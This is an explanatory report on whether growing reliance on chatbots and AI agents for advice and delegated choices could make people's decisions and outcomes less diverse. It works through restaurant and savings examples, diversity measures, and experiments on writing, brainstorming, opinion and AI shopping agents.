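# Will growing reliance on chatbots for decisions make real-world outcomes less diverse?

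## What does it mean for decisions and outcomes to become less diverse?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to write, to look things up, and to make decisions such as which phone to buy, where to put their savings, what to study, or whether to see a doctor about a rash. About half of adults in the United States used them by February 2026, according to *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026). A few companies build the models behind most of these conversations, and researchers have begun to ask whether people who consult the same few systems will end up making the same choices. They often call this worry homogenisation. They use the term monoculture for when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike.

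Much of the evidence so far comes from writing and brainstorming, where two people can produce the same story. Decisions differ in an important way, because one person's choice can prevent another's, as when two people want the last table at a restaurant.

### Advice, choice and outcome

Suppose 100 people in a town want dinner on the same evening. The town has ten restaurants, A to J, each with room for 20 diners. If they chose on their own, 20 people would pick A, 16 B, 14 C, 12 D, 10 E, 8 F, 8 G, 6 H, 4 I and 2 J, so everyone would get a table.

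Now suppose that all 100 people first ask a chatbot, and it names A every time. Half of each restaurant's usual customers follow the advice and the other half go where they would have gone anyway, so 60 people choose A and the other nine restaurants get 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A is now the modal option, the one that the group chooses most often, by a wide margin. But A can seat only 20, so 40 people have to eat somewhere else. If they spread over the other nine restaurants in proportion to the customers already there, each of the nine doubles its number of customers, and the final count is 20, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the same as it would have been without the chatbot. The outcome, meaning what results after prices, shortages and other people's choices have limited what each person can get, has lost no variety, although 40 people did not get the table they wanted.

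The result could easily be different. If the 40 ask the chatbot again, and it sends them to B until B is full, then to C, then to D, those three restaurants and A end up with 20 diners each, while the other six have only 20 in total.

Two quantities govern the step from advice to choice. The adoption share is the fraction of people making a given kind of decision who consult an assistant about it (here, all of them). Pass-through is the share of a difference in advice that shows up as a difference in final choices (here, one half). Chen and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to real restaurants in five American cities. If a fraction α of dining decisions moves from people's actual habits to a model's recommendations, a restaurant's visits change by

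α × (its share of recommendations − its share of actual visits) × total visits.

For restaurant A, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 40 extra customers. The formula describes only choices, because it has no limit on how many customers a restaurant can take.

People can rate a chatbot's advice highly without it changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the researchers detected no difference in donation decisions between the groups.

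When many AI agents make the same choice, limited capacity and rising prices can undo much of the concentration. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation of road freight in which 50 AI agents, each acting for a firm with goods to move, hired trucks from 20 carriers every day for a month. On the first day, the most popular carrier drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. As its trucks filled up and its price rose, the agents began to pick others. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79 percent to about 42 percent, which is still more than twice what random picking would give, while the average price the agents paid nearly doubled.

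The freight agents made the choices themselves. This is delegation, in which an AI agent makes and carries out the choice, whereas advice is a recommendation that the person may follow, change or ignore. Diners can already get both. Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* describes an advice service that lists restaurants with available tables and links to the booking page, where the user completes the booking. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini can also telephone a restaurant and accept a later table if the instructions that the user approved beforehand allow it, though it cannot pay a deposit. British restaurants have reported trouble with automated booking requests, which emerged alongside the British launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking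 operations* (2026). With full delegation, pass-through no longer depends on persuading the user, because the agent's pick is the final choice, except where the user has set limits.

### How a chatbot arrives at a recommendation

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that training on text has adjusted until the model predicts well which word comes next. When someone asks where to eat, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. A restaurant's name appears when the question and the words before it make that name probable, which depends heavily on what people have written about the place. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reviews on the website Yelp predicted whether models recommended a restaurant far better than its star rating did. Many chatbots also run a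 web search and add the results to the text from which the model predicts. A personalised assistant also has information about the user's traits or past behaviour, which a generic assistant lacks. Two strangers who ask a generic assistant the same question therefore get answers drawn from the same probabilities. The answers may still differ because the model picks words partly by chance (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*). Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, repeated identical questions about where to eat and drink in Bali and found that, on average, only 22 to 45 percent of the venues named in either of two answers from the same assistant appeared in both.

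### Between people, and within one person

Between-person variety is how much different people's choices differ from one another. Within-person variety is how much one person's own choices differ across occasions. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a town has 100 diners and ten restaurants, each big enough to seat everyone. At first, each restaurant has ten loyal customers who eat there every night for ten nights. No one's choices vary, but the diners are spread evenly over the ten restaurants each night. Then a chatbot gives everyone the same schedule, with a different restaurant each night. Each person now tries ten restaurants in ten nights, but all 100 people eat at the same one each night. Every restaurant serves 100 dinners over the ten nights in both cases, so its total sales would not change.

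Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on past behaviour, have known for years that each person's choices can be varied even when everyone's choices are alike. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) gives the example of a system that shows every user the same five very different items. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most of the recommenders made individuals' consumption more varied as more people adopted them, but reduced variety across the whole population, by as much as 28 percent for one algorithm. With the most accurate recommender, variety across the population fell at first but recovered once everyone used it.

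Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty, which is a property of a single item, with diversity, which is a property of a set. If the chatbot sends everyone to the same obscure restaurant that nobody had tried before, every choice is novel but the set of choices has no diversity.

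### Measuring variety

Researchers measure diversity in several ways, and readers need to know what each measure counts to follow the later comparisons between studies. The table applies five of these measures to the town. The column for seated diners assumes that people who find A full ask the chatbot again. If they instead spread out among the other restaurants, the figures are the same as without the chatbot.

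| Measure | Choices without chatbot | Advice | Choices with chatbot | Diners seated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of price paid | 80 | 0 | 40 | 79 |
| Normalised Shannon entropy | 0.94 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.13 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| One minus the Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.16 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, suits choices that are numbers, such as how much to save or spend. Suppose dinner costs $30 at A, $20 at B, C and E, and $40 at the rest. Without the chatbot, the average bill is $30 and 80 of the 100 people pay $10 more or less than that, so the variance is 0.8 × 10², or 80. With the chatbot, only 40 people do, so the variance halves to 40. Variance depends on how far apart the choices are, whatever the number of options in use. If 50 people ate at B and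 50 at D, only two options would be in use, but the variance would be 100, higher than without the chatbot.

The other measures are calculated from each restaurant's share of the diners, s. Shannon entropy is −Σ s ln s, summed over all the restaurants. Dividing it by the natural logarithm of the number of restaurants gives the normalised form, which is 1 when diners are spread evenly across the restaurants and 0 when they all pick the same one. For the town without the chatbot, the normalised entropy is 2.155 / 2.303, or about 0.94.

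The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares. It comes from economists' studies of industrial concentration and is now used mainly in competition law. Here a high value means little variety. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) explains the index as the probability that two books taken at random from a bookcase are of the same type. In the town, the chance that two random diners choose the same restaurant rises from 13 to 38 percent. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular restaurants that would produce the same value, and this number falls from 7.8 to 2.6.

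The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, here measures how unequally diners are divided among restaurants. With n restaurants listed from least to most popular, each restaurant's running total is its own share of diners plus the shares of all those before it. If T is the sum of these n totals, the coefficient is (n + 1 − 2T)/n. In the town, T is 4.0 without the chatbot and 2.5 with it, so the coefficient is 0.30 without the chatbot and 0.60 with it. One minus the coefficient measures variety, and with ten options this measure cannot fall below 0.10.

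The name can cause mistakes because ecologists call one minus the HHI the Gini–Simpson index, and *The Preeminence of Ethnic Diversity in Scientific Collaboration* (2018) lists several other names for closely related quantities. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of chess players, measures the variety of openings as one minus the Gini coefficient but describes the result as the likelihood that two random games share an opening, a description that fits the HHI.

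Average pairwise similarity is a score of how alike two people's choices are, averaged over all pairs. If the score is 1 for the same restaurant and 0 otherwise, the average equals the HHI. The measure is more useful than the HHI when options can be partly alike. In the table, A and B are assumed to be noodle bars, so a pair with one person at each scores 0.5. When each person has made several choices, a common score is the Jaccard index, the number of items both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. A diner who visited A, B and C and one who visited B, C and D score 2/4. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) averages this score over all pairs of users to measure how alike their consumption is.

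All five measures in the table show diversity changing in the same direction, but this won't always happen. If five of the restaurants lost all their customers and the 100 diners split evenly over the other five, the HHI would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, indicating less variety. But one minus the Gini coefficient, calculated over the five restaurants still in use, would rise from 0.70 to 1, the score for a perfectly even split. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) notes that the Gini coefficient measures balance, not the number of options. If the calculation included the five empty restaurants, the score would fall to 0.50, so the result depends on whether the researcher has a list of the places that nobody picked.

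Pitenin had such a list, of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two districts of Bali, and put 96 questions to four assistants, 2,208 times in all. The assistants never recommended 85.6 percent of the venues. Had they picked at random, the same number of recommendations would have missed only about 13 percent. Yet the most-recommended venue received just 1.9 percent of the recommendations, which puts the HHI below 0.02. By coverage this is extreme narrowness, and by concentration there is hardly any. Both descriptions are correct, and a café owner whom no assistant ever mentions will care about the first. (Norly, the company that paid for and ran the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.)

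### Compared with what?

The town's HHI was already 0.13 without the chatbot, compared with 0.10 for a perfectly even split, so the chatbot did not cause that difference. Convergence means a fall in variety between people compared with what would have happened without the assistant, and the hard part of any study is finding out what would have happened.

Even without chatbots, people don't choose independently. They use search engines and bestseller lists, ask friends, and follow fashion. In October 2006, researchers placed cards on randomly selected tables at a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 dishes on its menu (Duke Today, 2009). *Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2009) found that demand for the five most popular dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent when the cards showed diners a ranking of them. A chatbot that recommends the same five dishes to people who would otherwise have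 read the card may change their orders very little.

A shared source of information doesn't always favour the biggest names. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* found that chain restaurants lost market share as Yelp spread. Chen and colleagues get a similar result for language models when they compare recommendations with where people eat. Even when choosing from a fixed list of 100 real restaurants, the models left out 41.5 percent of them on average. But people already rely heavily on chains. In the paper's calculation, with α at 10 percent, the average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and the average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. Advice that looks narrow on its own could therefore make spending less concentrated by brand.

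Comparing the years before and after chatbots arrived does not settle the question either, because choices may already have been converging. In the board game Go, professionals' opening moves were growing more alike before superhuman programs appeared, and Youngblood and colleagues link this to many small groups of players merging into a few large ones. An experiment with a control group is a cleaner test. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in an online music store that randomly assigned customers to one of four recommenders or to none. Three of the four groups given recommendations bought a more diverse range of music than the group given none. In a follow-up with more recommenders, one standard type reduced the diversity of sales across the store, random suggestions increased it, and the others made no difference.

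## What have studies of creative work and opinion found?

Most experiments on whether AI makes people more alike have asked them to write something or think up ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 19 of these studies. Each study compared people who used generative AI with people who didn't, and measured how similar the finished ideas, texts or designs were from one person to the next. The people who used AI produced more similar work. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers varied their methods and checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect.

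*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an average effect of d = 0.334. This means AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation (the typical distance between individual scores and their average). If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 59 percent chance that a random piece from the AI group resembles the rest of its group more closely than a random piece from the other group resembles its own. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

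The size of the effect depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into divergent thinking (such as listing creative uses for a paperclip), idea generation (such as proposing ways to improve public transport), writing, and visual art. Convergence was strongest in idea generation, and the other three did not clearly differ from one another. Dolan suggests that people rely more on a chatbot's predictable suggestions when the problem is well defined. Someone who asks which phone to buy also has a well-defined problem, though they are choosing among existing products rather than inventing one.

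Some of the 19 studies were quasi-experiments, which compared groups that researchers had not assigned at random, such as essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. These also showed a small convergence. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, makes a similar comparison using personal statements by 372,793 university applicants. Another version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, covers four American universities and reports that essays contained more varied words but less varied ideas after ChatGPT's release in 2022. ChatGPT may not be the only cause. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions but let universities consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives, which gave many applicants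 a new reason to write about it.

A few of the pooled studies also gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still seemed more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this finding as preliminary. If it holds, experiments will increasingly underestimate convergence, because many people in the groups without AI will have used it before.

### Stories, toys and the same few ideas

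In the best-known experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, for a three-sentence story idea, and one could ask it for up to five ideas. Nearly nine in ten of those who could use GPT-4 did. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had been able to use AI. They rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1 percent higher than the unaided group's for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was. Writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test gained the most.

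Doshi and Hauser measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored how close each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unaided stories scored about 90 on average. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. Stories by writers who used GPT-4 were also about 4 points closer to its ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers had built on those ideas.

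Brainstorming can produce much more obvious convergence. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung had asked each person for one idea for a gift, a toy, or a new use for a household object. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were more creative on average but less varied as a set. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94 percent of the ChatGPT-assisted ideas overlapped, and nine people working independently all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, a research centre that two of the authors belong to. Every idea from the people without ChatGPT was unique. The toy task was the most striking example, but ChatGPT significantly reduced diversity in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments.

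Ideas produced with ChatGPT might be more alike because each user fixates on its first suggestion and stops exploring, or because it gives different users the same ideas. We can't tell which from an experiment that collects only one idea per person. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) collected many from each person in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their 33 participants spent eight minutes on each of four tasks, such as making a jigsaw puzzle more engaging or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for two of the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts like "Turn it upside down", for the other two.

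Each person's own ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike. This supports the second explanation. ChatGPT users would have had trouble noticing this similarity, since their own lists were longer than before and covered more categories. The study was small, and it compared ChatGPT with the cards, so it doesn't show how either compares with working unaided.

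How a company trains its model may also matter. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with help from either the original GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Essays became more alike only with InstructGPT.

If people converge because they receive the same ideas, giving them different ideas should prevent it. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested this by adapting Doshi and Hauser's experiment. They had a language model write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented characters, such as Carlos, a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who loves comedy. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from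 one of Doshi and Hauser's prompts. Writers could then request plots, which the researchers drew at random from the 300. The table shows how similar each finished story was to the others in its group in both experiments.

| Source of the AI's ideas | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt for every writer on a topic (2024) | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Ten invented characters (2025) | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

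With the ten characters, AI did not make the stories more alike. Wan and Kalman analysed only 97 stories, so they could easily have missed a small effect. But the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their figures, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, are about −1.4 to 0.4 points for one idea and −1.3 to 0.6 for up to five. Both ranges exclude the increases that Doshi and Hauser estimated. In one of Wan and Kalman's analyses, stories written with one AI plot were more varied than unaided stories, though a more conservative test of the same data did not confirm this.

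The researchers had to arrange this variety themselves, and the experiment gives no reason to expect it from an ordinary chatbot whose users all ask for a story about another planet.

### How much of the suggestion people keep

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could ask GPT-4 for ideas but couldn't discuss them with it, and they earned nothing extra for a better story. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) changed both conditions. In one randomised trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use GPT-5 mini however they liked.

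Most of them asked the AI for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very alike. Many of the stories began with the words "I woke up". But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits restored much of the variety. On embedding-based measures, the AI's first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the final texts were. The final texts were still significantly more alike than unaided writing in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the story trial, editing almost eliminated the convergence in wording but not in content and style, much as in the admissions essays.

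Jo and Raghavan also varied the bonuses, so that half the people competed to be the most original and the other half had to meet a fixed standard of quality. Among those who used AI to write the camera pitch, the people competing on originality produced more varied texts on six of the seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. In both trials, AI users rewarded for originality still produced less varied texts than people who wrote alone.

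In the pitch trial, the people competing on originality kept using AI but copied less of what it wrote. The median share of their final text that came from the AI was 67 percent, compared with 87 percent for those working to the quality standard. In the story trial, people who copied little wrote stories about as varied as unaided ones. As with pass-through from advice to choices, similar suggestions made the results similar mainly where people kept them. The evidence on copying is only a correlation, since people chose how much to copy, and those who copied little may have had more ideas of their own. Participants with more experience of AI tended to copy more. If experience is the cause, pass-through could rise as people get used to chatbots, but people who like to copy may simply use AI more often.

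Wan and Kalman report a related result from a 2024 study of advertising by Chen and Chan. Adverts became 60 percent more similar when people had AI ghostwrite them, and 32 percent more similar when people wrote their own and had AI review them. Variety seems to fall more when people hand over more of the work, which is a reason to expect delegation to have a larger effect than advice.

Using more than one assistant might help keep people's ideas diverse. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some had no AI, some had a single general-purpose assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both models at once, each with its own role. On the argumentative essay, for instance, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.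 The researchers used another model to extract each essay's key points, then calculated how similar these points were across people who had answered the same question. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

The single assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, while the pair made almost no difference. Essay quality improved by a similar amount in both AI groups. But the evidence for a difference between one assistant and two is weaker than these averages suggest. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6.5 percent of the time. The pair also used both different roles and different models, so it's unclear from the experiment which of these preserved variety. Participants with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused and found the help less useful, so people may not choose this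 arrangement.

### Opinions, and texts that express them

An assistant may change what people write without changing what they believe, or the reverse. Jakesch and colleagues measured both writing and beliefs in a 2023 experiment. They asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model set up to favour one side. The model influenced the opinions people expressed in their texts, as Anderson and colleagues note, and it also shifted their answers in an attitude survey afterwards.

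*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) lists steering people towards a model's viewpoint as a kind of homogenisation. But opinions can all shift in one direction without becoming more alike. Suppose two people rate their support for a policy at 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale. If an assistant moves each up one point, they end up at 3 and 7, still four points apart. If it moves each halfway towards 5, they end up at 3.5 and 5.5, only two points apart. To detect convergence, a study has to report the spread of opinions as well as the average.

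Two other experiments used AI to help people discuss politics. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues used a language model to suggest more polite and understanding phrasing for people's messages. People rated the conversations more highly, but their policy positions did not systematically change. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues had an AI mediator combine the views of a small group into a shared statement, which increased agreement among the members. Reading one another's opinions without the mediator did not have the same effect. The mediator was designed to find agreement, so its success doesn't show that ordinary chatbots make people's opinions more similar when nobody has asked them to.

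Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, found what looks like strong convergence, but they measured only text. They arranged each network as a five-by-five grid and gave each position a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. In one network all the participants were people, and in another half were people and half were copies of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

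A language model then coded every statement as 1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral), and the researchers used the variance of these codes to measure polarisation. The variance started at about 0.99, with the two sides almost evenly balanced, and fell to 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in the mixed one. However, the participants were trying to guess what a group would accept, and each took part only once, so nobody could change their mind. The wording of the task also affected the results. Networks made up only of Grok ended at 0.36 when Grok was told to give the group's view, but at 0.57 when it was told to give its own.

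The gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each of them only once. They ran the all-Grok network 21 times with the same instructions, and the confidence interval they report implies that its final score had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs, which is larger than the gap.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), 711 participants rated their stance on seven controversial topics, then discussed in small groups the topic that most divided their session. The discussion had four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that argued firmly for the participant's own position. In others, its suggestions were also based on the rest of the group's views and were meant to find common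 ground.

People used these suggestions heavily. GPT-4o wrote 45 percent of the messages in sessions where it argued for each person's own position and 37 percent in the common-ground sessions. People sent nearly all of the suggestions they used without editing them. Yet only 6.4 percent of participants changed their stance at any point. Researchers who looked only at the messages would have missed this, because GPT-4o wrote a large share of them.

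The larger change was in whom people talked to. With the common-ground suggestions, people increasingly ended up in groups with others who disagreed with them. The correlation between the stances of people in the same group fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, a significant drop compared with sessions without AI. The suggestions that reinforced each person's own position had no significant effect on this correlation, but differences in opinion between groups grew faster than without AI. In later sessions, Huq and colleagues replaced the suggested messages with a written instruction to acknowledge other people's points and find common ground. The instruction had no detectable effect on how mixed the groups were.

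## What has to be true for those findings to carry over to decisions?

Some researchers expect the convergence found in writing to spread to how people think, and from there to what they choose. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that convergence starts with language, because models tend to produce common phrasing and people who write with them pick it up. Viewpoints then converge, according to the paper, because what comes to mind when people think depends partly on their surroundings. Those surroundings normally differ from person to person, but a chatbot that offers millions of people the same suggestions creates a "globally shared ideational context". Reasoning converges too if people come to treat the step-by-step format of a model's answers as the correct way to think.

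Only one sentence, near the end, discusses decisions. It cites a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan for the point that decisions can get worse overall when decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm, even the best one. That result assumes a shared algorithm, so it doesn't show that people who write similarly will make similar decisions.

Even if language becomes more uniform, viewpoints may not, because people can disagree in the same style. Sourati and other colleagues later analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21 to 50 percent, but 87 percent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original.

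*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the argument to shopping. Human shoppers differ in income, taste and experience, while language models tend to reproduce the average patterns in their training data, and the leading models learn from much the same text. So if AI agents do the buying, demand could become more uniform. The paper also lists things that could keep demand varied, such as differences between models, randomness in their answers, and information about each user. It presents these ideas as a research agenda and doesn't test them.

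Both arguments depend on the same four conditions. Many people have to consult an assistant about the decision, the advice they get has to be similar, they have to follow it, and nothing can undo the effect afterwards, the way full restaurants and rising freight prices did in the earlier examples. If any condition fails completely, outcomes don't converge. More often, each will hold to some degree, and a small model shows how the first three combine.

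### A model of advice and variety

Suppose that each person in a large group receives a $100 bonus and decides how much of it to save. Without an assistant they would save $50 on average, with a variance V of 100, which means a standard deviation of $10. Now a share s of them consult an assistant that names the same amount to everyone. Each of these users moves a fraction w of the way from the unaided choice to the advice:

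final choice = (1 − w) × unaided choice + w × advice.

Psychologists call w the weight of advice. It is the distance someone's answer moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their original answer and the advice (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). In this model it equals pass-through. The examples below use 0.37, the figure for advisers of no particular reputation in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. At that weight, someone who would have saved $40 and hears "$50" saves $43.70.

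The variance of the whole population has three parts. People who don't ask are as varied as before, and they make up a share 1 − s of the population, so they contribute (1 − s)V. Users have all moved the same fraction of the way towards the same point, so the distance between any two of them shrinks to 1 − w of what it was. Variance is measured in squared distances, so theirs falls to (1 − w)²V, and they contribute s(1 − w)²V. The last part appears when the advice differs from the average unaided choice by some gap d. The users' average then moves by wd while everyone else's stays put, and this distance between the two groups adds s(1 − s)w²d². Altogether:

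population variance = (1 − s)V + s(1 − w)²V + s(1 − s)w²d².

The formula assumes that users would otherwise have chosen much like non-users.

If 30 percent of people ask and the advice is $50, so that d is zero, the variance falls from 100 to about 82 and the standard deviation falls by about 9.5 percent. If everyone asks, the variance falls to about 40. Most of the writing experiments correspond to the case where everyone asks, so their results would overstate the effect on a population in which only some people do.

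Variety can also increase. The table shows the population variance when the assistant recommends saving $50 or $80, and when an agent saves that amount for the user, so w = 1.

| Share using the assistant | Advice: $50 | Advice: $80 | Agent saves $50 | Agent saves $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 94 | 105 | 90 | 171 |
| 30% | 82 | 108 | 70 | 259 |
| 60% | 64 | 93 | 40 | 256 |
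| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

When 30 percent of people ask an assistant, variance rises if the advice is more than about $25 from the average. Users become more like one another, but they now differ from everyone else. As adoption grows, fewer non-users remain, and variance eventually falls whatever the advice is. A study done while few people use assistants could therefore find variety increasing, and its readers could wrongly expect that to continue.

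People who don't use chatbots might change too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati's view that they will feel pressure to think and speak like people who do. If they also copied users' savings habits, the gap between the groups would close and variety would fall sooner.

All of this depends on the assistant giving everyone the same number. If it instead tells each person to do what they were already leaning towards, they will make the same choice they would have made without it. Variety would then stay the same even if everyone consulted the assistant and trusted it completely.

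Part of the fall in variance comes from taking any advice, even when people get it from different sources. Suppose everyone asked a different friend, and the friends' suggestions were independent and as varied as people's own choices. At the same weight of 0.37, the variance would be (1 − w)²V + w²V, or about 53. For people who would otherwise have asked a friend, switching to the shared assistant lowers the variance from 53 to 40, a much smaller drop than from 100 to 40.

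The assumption that everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the advice is doubtful. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54 but ignored it entirely in 29 percent of their responses. Suppose that 37 percent of users save exactly what the assistant recommends and the rest ignore it. The average weight is still 0.37, but with everyone asking and advice of $50, the variance falls only to 63. More than a third of people now save exactly the same amount. This clustering hardly changes the variance, but it would show up in a measure of concentration such as the HHI. With 30 percent asking, a gap of about $11 between the advice and the original average is now enough to make the variance rise.

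The weight may be higher for AI advice. Participants in a forecasting experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave AI recommendations weights of 0.55 to 0.65. If everyone averaged their own estimate with the AI's, giving the AI's a weight of 0.65, the variance would fall to 12.

### How choosing differs from writing

A writer can paste a chatbot's words straight into an essay. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke as people wrote essays with GPT-3 or InstructGPT, so they could separate the person's text from the model's. The models supplied about a third of the characters. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike, mainly because of the model's text. GPT-3 did not make essays significantly more alike, and the points people wrote themselves were about as similar with InstructGPT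 as with GPT-3.

People can paste a chatbot's text straight into an essay, but its advice on whether to change jobs has to change their mind to affect what they do. In political discussions run by Huq and colleagues, people sent many AI-written messages, but few changed their stance. This weakens the case for extending the findings on writing to advice. It weakens the case for delegation much less, because the agent's pick goes into the shopping basket unchanged, like pasted text.

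Creative tasks are also open-ended. Two writers who receive the same plot can still write different stories, but two people who buy the recommended watch own the same watch, because a buyer can't partly follow the advice. On the other hand, when there are only a few options, there is less variety to lose. It is much less surprising for nine people to buy the same phone than for nine people to independently invent the same name for a toy.

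Much then depends on whether the assistant recommends what people would have bought anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers would choose a famous brand and 40 an obscure one, which gives an HHI of 0.52. If a fifth of each group follow an assistant that always recommends the famous brand, 68 people buy it and the HHI rises to 0.56. If the assistant always recommends the obscure brand, 52 people buy it and the HHI falls to 0.50. The case for convergence therefore looks strongest for small menus with one famous option, provided the assistant favours that option too.

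*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping agents on menus of this kind. Each agent saw eight real Amazon products in random positions on a mock shopping page and was told to choose one for a typical person with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time, twice the rate expected from random choice. When choosing staplers, the agents never picked some of the options. Human shoppers might favour the same products just as strongly, so these results show that the agents' choices are concentrated, but not necessarily that using agents would make purchases more alike. All three models are also old now, and newer ones may have different favourites. The products' shares changed substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini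 2.5 Flash with the official release.

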